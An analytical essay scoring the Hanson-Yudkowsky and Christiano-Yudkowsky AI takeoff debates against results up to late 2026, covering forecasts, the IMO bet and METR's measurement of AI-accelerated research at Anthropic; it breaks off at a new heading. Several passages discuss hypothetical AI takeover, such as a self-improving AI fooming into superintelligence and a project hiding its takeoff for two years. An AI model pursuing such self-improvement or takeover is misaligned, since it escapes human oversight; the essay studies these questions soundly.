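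Yudkowsky had expected computing power to matter much less. In a comment on 2 December 2008 he guessed that someone could build a mind about as capable as a person's on an ordinary desktop computer, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996". He called this a rough estimate with "no real numbers behind it". Cotra's estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is 500,000 times as many as a processor that performs two billion a second.

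Several readers of the 2023 comparison defended Yudkowsky. One asked whether researchers in 2008 would have gained more from the chips of 2023 without the research papers, or from the papers without the chips. The reader thought the papers would have helped far more, because researchers had no use for so much computing power until they invented programs that could exploit it. Another pointed out that a laptop can run a small language model, although training one takes far more computing power. The LessWrong member replied that such models were much worse than the largest ones, and that a mind that cannot keep learning is missing a big part of intelligence.

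The growth rates that Epoch AI measured are consistent with both sides' views, since better methods contributed almost as much as bigger machines. It is harder to say whether those methods count as a few deep insights or many small ones. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. A commenter expected the essential difference to be more computation and at most two new ideas. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had defined "insight" precisely enough to decide between these accounts.

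In his 2021 conversations with Ngo, Yudkowsky attributed the need for huge amounts of computation to the limits of the researchers rather than to any fact about computer science. Perhaps cleverer people could have made the same progress with a desktop, but his 2008 forecast was about what actual researchers would do, and it was wrong.

### "Emphatically not"

Yudkowsky recalled being asked whether he used neural networks in his work on AI and answering "emphatically not". The other person liked them because they solved problems in ways nobody understood, and Yudkowsky replied that not knowing how your AI works is bad.

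He then listed five ways people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence. The first was to calculate how many operations a brain performs each second, raise enough money for a supercomputer that matches it, and run the best available neural network. He granted that such hopes are "not necessarily false", and thought that two of the five, copying a brain piece by piece and evolving one by brute force, would eventually work with enough resources. He did not say the same of the supercomputer plan, which is fairly close to what developers ended up doing.

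The other half of Yudkowsky's complaint has held up better. He warned that anyone who built an AI this way would be unable to predict that it would do anything good. People still can't determine a large network's goals by examining its internal workings, and his 2025 book with Nate Soares relies heavily on this point. He was wrong that the method was a poor way to build capable AI, but his concern about its safety remains unresolved.

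In September 2021, in comments to the investor Jaan Tallinn, Yudkowsky acknowledged that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than in the picture he had argued for with Hanson. He took this as a reminder that reality may be more extreme than the part of his argument he felt sure of. This reading is only partly justified. Progress was faster than he expected, but it came from scale, which any company with enough money could buy. This makes a takeover by one project less likely than if progress had come from a secret insight.

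### Specialists and toasters

Yudkowsky better predicted how broad AI systems would be. On 3 December 2008 he argued that no one would get human-like performance in a single field, such as biology research, without a mind that could also learn many other jobs. He compared a system limited to one field to an economy that could manufacture toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. He allowed that a program could beat people at one thing in an inhuman way, as Deep Blue did, and AlphaGo Zero fits this exception.

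The most capable systems of 2026 are general. The same model writes programs, translates and answers questions about biology, and developers did not build it by joining separate specialist systems. In 2021 Yudkowsky went further, saying that Hanson had not expected anything like GPT-3 to exist and that reality was even further from Hanson's position than Yudkowsky's own view had been. He recalled telling Hanson that people have a visual cortex but no part of the brain for designing cars.

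The LessWrong member searched the book for the argument about cars and did not find it. The passage about toasters predicts that capable systems will be broad, but not that their architecture will be simple, and the simplicity was the more surprising thing about GPT-3. It is also unclear how wrong Hanson was on this question, because Yudkowsky was criticising his own guess at Hanson's view, which he warned might be a "straw misrepresentation". In "Wrapping Up", Hanson described many developers who use a common architecture and improve their systems by adding content, and each of those systems could be broad.

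### Whether AIs can share what they learn

Yudkowsky expected gains to stay inside one AI because they would be hard to transfer to others. In 2008 a researcher could get databases of examples for a program to learn from, but could not buy what another program had already learned and plug it in. If two AIs saw an apple and each formed its own concept of it, their thoughts would be "written in a different language". Improvements to source code would be just as hard to pass on, since nearly every project used a different design. He expected this barrier to grow as AIs became more sophisticated, at least for a while.

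Hanson replied that almost every technology begins with a "dizzying variety" of designs and then converges on one that later seems obvious. His examples included steam-powered cars and pneumatic tubes for mail. He thought the variety in AI reflected the habits of academic visionaries and that commercial developers would try much harder to match standards.

AI did converge, first on neural networks and then largely on one kind, the transformer, which a team at Google introduced in 2017. An improvement to transformers can help with speech, images and text. Developers routinely adapt a network trained on one set of data to another task, and they have connected language models to networks that process images. When two models are adjusted versions of the same original, developers can sometimes combine them by averaging their weights.

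The LessWrong member scored both learned content and algorithms for Hanson. Several commenters disagreed about learned content. One thought that two language models trained separately could hardly exchange knowledge, except by training one on the other's output. A second observed that companies mostly train each new system from scratch and throw the old one away, and said this should surprise anyone who shared Hanson's view. A third replied by citing research on combining networks and noted that hobbyists were already transferring abilities from GPT-4 to smaller models by training them on its output.

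Yudkowsky also made an exception in 2008 for AIs with the same architecture, which he thought could pass on what they had learned "with a fair amount of work". Averaging two versions of one model fits that exception. His larger mistake was assuming that designs would stay as diverse as they were. He told Hanson that anyone who expected this to change had to make the case, and Hanson's case turned out to be right.

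Companies share less than Hanson's picture of common standards and content suggests. In 2023 commenters could only guess how OpenAI had built GPT-4. Others still produced competing systems, and in late 2026 several companies have models of similar ability, which fits Hanson's remark that it was hard to imagine one project "zooming vastly ahead". But Yudkowsky expected a project to pull away only after its AI became able to improve itself strongly. Both men's views predict a close race until then, so the current one is hardly evidence for either.

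### What Yudkowsky's analysis ruled out

In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", also from 3 December, Yudkowsky listed paths that AI could take according to his analysis and paths that he expected it not to take. This list is the closest the debate came to a forecast that could be proved wrong.

| Path | His verdict in 2008 | The record to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers who only partly understand intelligence build an AI that thinks worse than they do but much faster, and it improves itself into a superintelligence | Possible, and the main nightmare | Has not happened |
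| Programmers push an AI that cannot do AI theory fairly smoothly up to average human ability | Possible but unlikely | The closest match so far |
| Programmers with deep understanding build an AI that changes itself only in ways they can prove safe | Possible, and the only good path he saw | Nobody has come near it |
| An AI that modifies itself climbs from stupidity to the level of a very smart person and then stops | Ruled out | Untested |
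| Programmers push an AI smoothly past a very smart person, and it keeps improving smoothly without a foom | Ruled out | Undecided |
| Many specialised AIs trade skills, and the whole economy speeds up together | Ruled out | Specialists have not prevailed, but shared growth remains possible |

Yudkowsky said that the second path would count as "a hit against me to some degree". He added the condition that such an AI must already use huge amounts of hardware or make poor use of more, which would explain why it did not foom when given more. Large language models do use huge amounts of hardware, so he described something like the 2020s in advance, but as the path he thought less likely.

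The fifth path is the most useful for the coming years, though it is hard to say when it begins. Present systems beat most experts at some tasks and at others make mistakes few adults would make, so nobody can place them at one point on a line from average to very smart. Developers have also begun to hand parts of AI research to their models, which may soon remove the limit that defined the second path.

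A few years of smooth progress would not be enough to refute Yudkowsky. On 11 December he wrote that his argument would still hold if takeoff took two years rather than one week. Hanson replied that if people noticed the AI after the first year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep its secret for two years. If AIs did most of the research for a decade and many companies still advanced together, that would count heavily against him.

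### Tested concepts or personal hunches

A forecaster's record supports a method only where the method produced the forecasts. Several of the claims rested on something else.

| Claim | What it rested on | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson: emulation comes first | Projected trends, and the opinions of older AI researchers | Very probably wrong |
| Hanson: Cyc is a promising approach | Lenat's lesson from his earlier program | Wrong |
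| Hanson: an AI must inherit human content | The way other complex systems build up | Right so far |
| Hanson: designs converge and improvements spread | The history of other technologies | Right about designs, partly right about sharing |
| Yudkowsky: a desktop computer is enough | A guess | Undecided in principle, a poor guide in practice |
| Yudkowsky: insight matters more than computing power | Reasoning about brains, evolution and how minds work | Wrong about the 2010s, undecided about the future |
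| Yudkowsky: human-like ability will be broad | Reasoning about how abilities depend on one another | Right so far |
| Yudkowsky: learning stays inside one AI | The state of AI in 2008, and reasoning about concepts | Mostly wrong for systems of similar design |

Hanson did best when he used a regularity seen in many technologies, and worst when he relied on Lenat or on senior researchers to judge AI's prospects. This fits his rule of testing concepts on nearby cases. But the rule didn't tell him which experts to trust, and people also call deferring to experts the outside view.

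Yudkowsky's worst miss on sharing is odd because it broke his own rule. He had told Hanson to be suspicious of anyone who extends a pattern past a change in its cause. The variety of designs in 2008 came from small academic projects with little reason to cooperate, but he expected it to last into a period when companies would spend fortunes on the same problem. His success in predicting breadth came from the kind of loose causal reasoning he recommended.

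The LessWrong member concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, and that this supported his policy of not relying on concepts that have yet to yield good predictions. Of the five predictions the comparison treated as fairly clear, three favoured Hanson (sharing content, sharing algorithms and the importance of computing power) and two favoured Yudkowsky (Cyc and emulation). Coin tosses would give Hanson at least three of the five half the time. The two predictions about sharing both succeeded because of the convergence on neural networks, so they are hardly separate successes.

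Other readers judged the posts differently. One who had reread parts of the debate thought Yudkowsky came off better, because his arguments could be repaired while Hanson's position was hard to defend. Another suggested that if people still argue about how a prediction turned out after its time has passed, it may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting. This criticism fits the claims about insight and content, but it is too harsh on the claims about Cyc and desktop computers, which were clear enough. In 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano tried to avoid this problem by looking for a bet they could settle later.

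## The 2021 search for a bet, and how AI forecasts have scored since

By 2021 Christiano had replaced Hanson as the leading defender of a gradual takeoff, a position he had set out in his February 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". He held it less firmly than Hanson did, and still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

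### A weaker version comes first

Christiano's argument has two premises. A somewhat worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, and a somewhat worse version of a world-changing AI would have almost as large an effect. If both hold, AI will be transforming the world before anyone builds the most powerful kind. Christiano thought that technology had mostly followed this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He called this takeoff "slow", but he expected AI to have large effects sooner than people who imagined a sudden jump from an ordinary world did.

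Under the economic test he proposed, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. Someone who expects a foom thinks the world will skip the four-year doubling.

The test is partly an outside view. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano listed how long each doubling of world output had taken since the year 0: roughly 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20. Each took at least a third as long as the one before, so a jump from a doubling time of more than four years to less than one would break the pattern. Researchers at AI Impacts searched economic history for earlier violations of the same rule. One near miss came after 1300, when output doubled in 300 years after failing to double over the previous 1,200. The rule held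 only because of an earlier doubling, and the researchers thought the case might be different anyway, because output had fallen between 1100 and 1300.

Christiano also used causal reasoning to explain why the rise from chimpanzees to humans, which he considered the best argument for a fast takeoff, was a poor guide. He argued that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, and that a quality nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly. AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful at every stage, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. This is a sensible reason to discount one precedent, but it relies on the kind of causal judgement that Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued over in 2008.

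### Smooth progress that fails the test

World output turned out to be an awkward measure of takeoff. Kokotajlo (2020) objected to using it in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. The LessWrong post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves gradually but remains a tiny part of the economy until just before it becomes transformative.

A reply under the same post worked out when this would happen, assuming that AI can do anything people do. Suppose people produce 1 unit a year and AI's output triples annually. When AI also produces 1 unit, the total is 2, and a year later it is 1 + 3 = 4, which is the first one-year doubling. Four years before the total reached 2, AI produced only 1/81 of a unit, so the total roughly doubled over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output would make that a full doubling, so the takeoff counts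 as slow.

If AI's output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces half a unit and takes the total from 1.5 to 3. Over the four years before that, the total grew by only about half, plus ordinary growth. This takeoff counts as fast, although AI's output rose just as smoothly. So Christiano could be right that weaker versions come first, and takeoff could still be fast by his own test.

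### Two models that agreed about next year

On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a long, exasperated commentary on "Takeoff Speeds", and that night he and Christiano argued about it online for two hours. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, published the exchange on 22 November (MIRI, 2021).

Yudkowsky accepted that every invention has precursors but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology has even 10% of the effect. An hour before Fermi's pile became critical, it was almost critical but of little use. No cryptocurrency from a year before Bitcoin had most of its ideas and handled a tenth of its transactions. He also thought that regulation would keep most advances out of the economy. Designing a vaccine already took a day, he said, and the rest of the wait was bureaucratic. So he expected growth to continue at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone.

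Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's method, which treated smooth progress as the default and then showed only that each argument against it might fail. He asked how people would react to an essay that assumed a fast takeoff and criticised the arguments for a slow one. He suspected that readers were implicitly comparing AI to competitive manufacturing, a reference class that Christiano had never argued for. This was a fair criticism of the essay's structure, but Christiano did have a reason for the comparison. He said that large jumps come where few people have invested. Go programs, for example, leapt ahead when a big laboratory took over from individual programmers, but he expected companies to have spent trillions of dollars on AI by the time it could transform the world. Yudkowsky answered that the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first atomic pile were odd prototypes on the edge of well-funded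 fields.

Each of them named things that his model ruled out or made unlikely.

| Event before any AI takeover | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| World output doubles within four years | Probable | Almost certainly not |
| Output grows by 10% in one year | Very likely | Not forbidden, but would count for Christiano |
| Companies invest trillions in the technology that leads to AGI | Expected | "Pretty darn prohibited" |
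| Someone spends $1 billion on the crucial approach before anyone else has spent $100 million | Ruled out, roughly | Normal in the history of technology |
| An AI can foom in a day, and no earlier one could have done it in a month | Ruled out | Expected |

The disagreements in the table are large, but most would show up only near the end. Christiano said that Yudkowsky's model predicted crazy events at the end and none beforehand, so he couldn't tell what it ruled out. Codex, an AI coding assistant that had just come out, was an example. Christiano expected it to earn under $10 million a year at first and then to double its value annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two. He offered to bet on "literally anything else" against a path that Christiano specified. Christiano didn't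 want that bet, because he wouldn't be surprised if the product failed to make money either, only if its value jumped sharply.

They also lacked a common measure. Christiano wanted to use money, as a rough sign of whether people cared about an advance, but Yudkowsky thought that, because of regulation, what AI earned didn't reflect what it could do. When Christiano suggested measuring how fast the AI field was progressing, Yudkowsky asked what would go on the vertical axis of a graph of that progress.

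Yudkowsky later listed three things he thought likelier in Christiano's world than in his own: programmers at the level of one he knew earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent on training a single AI model, and a four-year doubling of the economy before the end of the world. Christiano did not expect many such programmers, nor did he expect the $10 trillion before people had already faced the danger from AI. That left the doubling, a bet Yudkowsky could hardly win until the world was about to end. Christiano suggested paying out early, for instance if output grew by 50% in a year after growing by less than 10% the year before, but admitted that the conditions were arbitrary.

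New AI results did not settle much either. In November Yudkowsky cited EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from 100,000 frames of play. He thought that, if the report was true, it contradicted Christiano's view in an area where DeepMind had made a substantial effort. Two weeks earlier he had shared another result as "an iota of evidence" for Christiano. Christiano's prediction depends on how crowded a research area is, so they would have had to agree on that to score either result.

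The difficulty follows from the weak inside view, which led Yudkowsky to spread his probability across a wide range of outcomes for the years before takeoff. A forecaster who does this is rarely very wrong about those years, but gets little credit when something surprising happens. Christiano said he was fine with a disagreement that produced no early evidence, as long as Yudkowsky stopped claiming that events like AlphaGo had proved him right.

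### The Olympiad bet

The one bet they agreed on started from a forecast on the site Metaculus. In late 2021, Metaculus gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025, under the rules of a challenge that researchers had set. The IMO is an annual contest in which the world's best school-age mathematicians attempt six problems. Yudkowsky said his own probability was at least double the Metaculus figure.

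Christiano first said 4%. Then he went through ten recent contests and imagined a very impressive theorem-proving program taking each one. He could picture it winning gold in two of them, thought four were tough but possible, and considered four unlikely. Gold sometimes required only four solved problems, which he had underestimated, so he raised his figure to 8%. He published the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*:

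- **Gold.** The event was that an "AI made before the IMO is able to get a gold" in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, under the challenge's time limits. Christiano was below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%.
- **The hardest problem.** Christiano put 4% on an AI being "able to solve the single hardest problem" in one of those contests. This usually meant problem 6, with a rule for exceptions. Yudkowsky gave no figure.

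Yudkowsky's own wording had been slightly different. He gave more than 16% to "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", and did not require a public release of the program. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said the largest source of confusion was the gap between the end of 2025 and the 2025 contest, and he hoped to settle the bet on the stricter version.

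In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI system had reached gold-medal standard on that year's IMO problems. One reader of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* thought the first announcement did not yet meet the terms, though it was close to a win for Yudkowsky. The market later resolved to yes, and another reader reported that Christiano had confirmed it. Both systems solved five problems and missed the sixth, so Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem did not fail along with his other one.

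### How far one result should move anybody

Yudkowsky gave the gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so the result favours Yudkowsky's model by a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky's model 67%, while someone who had given it 10% should move to 18%. Starting from 10%, it would take seven independent wins of this size to pass 90%.

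If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favour, and the even-handed observer would have moved to 52% for Christiano. Christiano said in advance that a gold would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit, and that no gold would earn Christiano an eighth of a bit.

This calculation assumes that each number reflects a model of how AI develops, which Christiano doubted. Each man had thought about the Olympiad for a few hours at most, and Christiano had never worked on theorem proving. He said in advance that losing would be weak evidence on deep facts about intelligence, on extrapolating trends (there was almost no trend to extrapolate), or on whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, since few people had worked on theorem proving. A commenter would have used a ratio of about 1.05, which moves the even-handed observer only to 51%. Christiano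 largely agreed, and moved his original suggestion of doubling Yudkowsky's weight into a footnote.

Oddly, he also said that an Olympiad win might raise his own probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. That implies a likelihood ratio of 2.3, more than he was offering other people. He reasoned that a win would suggest sudden bursts of engineering effort matter more than the steady growth of models. The systems that won in 2025 descended from general language models that companies had been enlarging for years, so this reasoning looks weaker than it did in 2022.

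A side bet that Christiano suggested in 2021 would have reduced Yudkowsky's credit. If an AI won gold, Christiano gave it only a 20% chance of solving all six problems, and he guessed that Yudkowsky, who expected AI to jump past the human range, might say 50%. Yudkowsky never adopted that figure. If he had, the score of five out of six would favour Christiano by 0.8 to 0.5, or 1.6 to 1, and the two results together would favour Yudkowsky by only 1.25 to 1. AI also approached gold gradually. An OpenAI program had solved two Olympiad problems by early 2022, and an AI reached silver-medal standard in July 2024.

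The bet also left out everybody who expected rapid progress without a foom. One commenter in 2022 gave 30%, with the intuition that the problem was easier than most people thought. Another took Yudkowsky's side "for different reasons" and believed that most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%. Suppose an observer had given equal weight to three views, with forecasts of 8%, 16% (Yudkowsky's) and 30%. After the gold medal, the weights become 15%, 30% and 56%. Yudkowsky's weight falls from 33% to 30%, even though he won the bet. When the market resolved, one reader remarked that they had lost track of which models had produced the disagreement.

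### Forecasts about money

Christiano and Yudkowsky also made predictions about money, but never made a formal bet on them. In 2021 Christiano guessed that the world was spending something like $10 billion a year on AI research, and he expected spending to rise to trillions. In 2026 Tom's Hardware reported, in "Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026", that those four companies alone planned that much capital investment in one year. Not all of it is for AI, and buildings and chips are not research. But spending on this scale is much closer to what Christiano described than to what Yudkowsky called prohibited. Yudkowsky allowed that the path to AGI might run through the middle of a gold rush, though he said this would sound a little less like the history of technology he knew.

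Christiano was less successful with Nvidia. He thought it was charging about ten times what its chips cost to make and that competitors would erode the markup, so he expected its shares to lag behind those of other companies exposed to AI. He had made the same bet the year before and lost. Yudkowsky offered no counter-forecast but said that people should be impressed if Christiano beat the market. Fortune's August 2026 article "Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates" reports a result that is hard to reconcile with rivals catching up quickly. Hanson also relied on the economic argument that competition wears down a leader's advantage, but with Nvidia this has taken longer than Christiano expected.

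### A tournament with 38 answers

A single bet between two people is a small sample. The Forecasting Research Institute collected a larger one in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another between June and October 2022. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) scored their forecasts on the 38 short-run questions that had been resolved by mid-2025.

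Overall, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. On AI, both groups underestimated progress, superforecasters more than experts. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute compared the probabilities each group had assigned to outcomes that later occurred. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and QuALITY is a test of understanding long passages.

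| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Scores reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Scores reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Scores reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad, the experts' forecasts were close to those of Christiano and Metaculus, and the superforecasters' were far lower. Bettors on the play-money market had been much more optimistic, with prices between 40% and 58% soon after it opened.

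Multiplying the four ratios favours the experts by about 65 to 1. That overstates the evidence, because faster-than-expected progress in language models probably caused all four surprises. The evidence is closer to a single result with a ratio between 2 and 4. It also applies only to AI benchmarks, since the experts had no such lead across all 38 questions.

### Whether base rates were to blame

Superforecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust. This probably contributed to their low forecasts, though that alone does not show that the outside view failed. Most things do not change much in three years, and a forecaster who starts from that fact needs strong evidence to predict that a machine will go from failing at Olympiad problems to matching gold medallists.

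But people who reasoned differently made similar mistakes. Christiano took an inside view, asking which of the problems a program could solve, and arrived at 8%. The experts knew how the models worked but gave every result in the table less than even odds. And if base rates were generally misleading over three years, superforecasters should have done worse than experts on the other questions too.

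Ignorance of AI could explain the gap between the groups just as well. A superforecaster in 2022 might not have known how quickly developers were enlarging their models. A third possibility is that superforecasters used the wrong outside view. Asking how often a test score leaps in three years and asking what has happened to scores as computation has grown both rely on past cases, but the second would have suggested faster progress. To separate these explanations, someone would have to read the forecasters' written reasons on the AI questions and check whether those who cited past cases did worse than others with the same knowledge of AI.

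The two groups also differed about the long run. The tournament's superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and the experts gave it 3%, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. The experts' odds were about eight times as high. The short-run scores are a modest reason to lean toward the experts about how soon AI will become powerful. They are much weaker evidence about extinction, which also depends on whether one system could take over and whether people could stop it. None of the four AI results is evidence about either question.

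### The expert panel in 2026

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute introduced a panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, whom it surveys about once a month. Its June 2026 post "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" covers a survey from April and May. The survey defined AGI as an AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The median forecast was an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Together the experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

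In 2022, superforecasters had expected less of AI than experts did, but here they gave a slightly earlier date. The questions differ, so this may not mean that superforecasters changed their minds more than experts did. The institute also wrote in "What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research" (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

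One could correct for this by taking an outside view of the forecasters, as Kahneman and Tversky did for planners. Panels have recently underestimated AI, so their current dates should probably move earlier. Road planners can estimate the size of such a correction from many finished projects, but for AI panels there is only one batch of forecasts, made in a single summer and wrong mostly because of a single trend. That is enough to estimate the direction of the correction but hardly its size.

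## Whether old trends hold once AI does the research

One way to correct the expert panels' forecasts is to extend the trend they underestimated. But in 2008 Yudkowsky warned against extending a trend past a change in what produces it, and AI systems now do part of the research that produces AI progress. That makes 2025 and 2026 the closest thing so far to a test of his dispute with Hanson. The test is incomplete because people still direct the research and most of the evidence comes from companies reporting on themselves.

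### Two trends that sped up in 2024

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI system completes half the time. Most of the tasks are in software. Horizons doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025 and faster from 2024 on, but how much faster depends on the tasks. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in "Time Horizon 1.1", the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied growth from tenfold to seventeenfold a year. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

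The forecast also depends on which years' trend one extends. In January 2026 Cotra, who had written the brain-based forecast of 2020, predicted how long the longest horizon would be at the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised this to 24 in case the recent speed-up was real, and put her 80th percentile at 40. The 89-day doubling time that METR published two weeks later would have implied a little over 100 hours.

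In February Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours, with a wide 95% interval (5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had so few tasks that long. In November METR published results from a larger set of tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report in The Information, the best systems could do tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. Horizons had therefore come close to Cotra's 80th percentile before the end of the year, but were well short of 100 hours.

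The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. "AI capabilities progress has sped up" reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. It has risen steadily since then, by 14 or 15 points a year. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

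In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam notes that about five points on the index corresponded to one doubling of the horizon at which a system succeeds 80% of the time. At that rate, 14 points a year implies a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a doubling every 3.7 months.

Both trends sped up too early for AI doing the research to be the main cause. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* dates the use of coding agents, which can edit whole files, to 2025. Before that, staff used chatbots to write short pieces of code and copied the output into text editors. A more likely cause is training on computer-checkable problems, which developers took up at about the time the trends sped up. This fits Yudkowsky's general warning, since the trends changed when the training method did, but he had a different cause in mind.

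### How much of the research AI does

*RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about Anthropic's own figures, reports that Claude was writing 80% of the company's code by mid-2026, up from less than 5% before Anthropic previewed its coding agent. Code output per person had risen eightfold, though that need not mean much more progress. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used ratings made by its own models to estimate that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

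OpenAI's *Research acceleration* report of November 2026 measures how often the company's agents finish research tasks on their own. Their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that some of the increase could come from staff changing which tasks they gave the agents as the agents improved.

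OpenAI's researchers still credited people with most of the key ideas behind its latest models. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the AI agents for three months. That suggests the agents are very useful, but people aren't good at judging how much a tool speeds them up. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report from Anthropic and found that a staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

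### METR's visit to Anthropic

If AI's share of the research matters, progress should have become faster. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of Anthropic's report gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure might be higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

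METR then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, with access to scores for unreleased models and about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) report how the estimate changes with the method.

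| How one estimates the speed-up | Result |
|---|---|
| The technical report on Anthropic's model Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, with unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4 times |

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast (80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72). METR thought other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

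These figures may be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's speed came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said the removed details could show others how to go faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but found it hard to say by how much.

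Staff said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive with the latest internal model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the staff were right, the company as a whole could have gained much less. If AI makes half of the work 12 times faster and doesn't change the other half, the whole takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54%, of the time it took before, so it goes only about 1.8 times as fast. This is Hanson's old point that a large gain in one part of a system usually improves the whole only a little.

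The result surprised many people who model AI progress in detail. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only a 1.15 to 1.3 times speed-up this year. Thezvi adds that the models Anthropic had released still showed a steady trend, apart from one jump. Forecasters who extend public trends may therefore learn of a change some months after it begins.

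A twofold speed-up at one company doesn't favour Yudkowsky much over Hanson, because both expected progress to accelerate once machines did the work of researchers. It counts mainly against people who thought the old rate would continue, though Epoch's figures for the whole industry still show nearly that rate. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what happens when each improved AI is used to develop the next, and a single faster year doesn't show whether those gains will grow or shrink.

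### How many doublings a doubling buys

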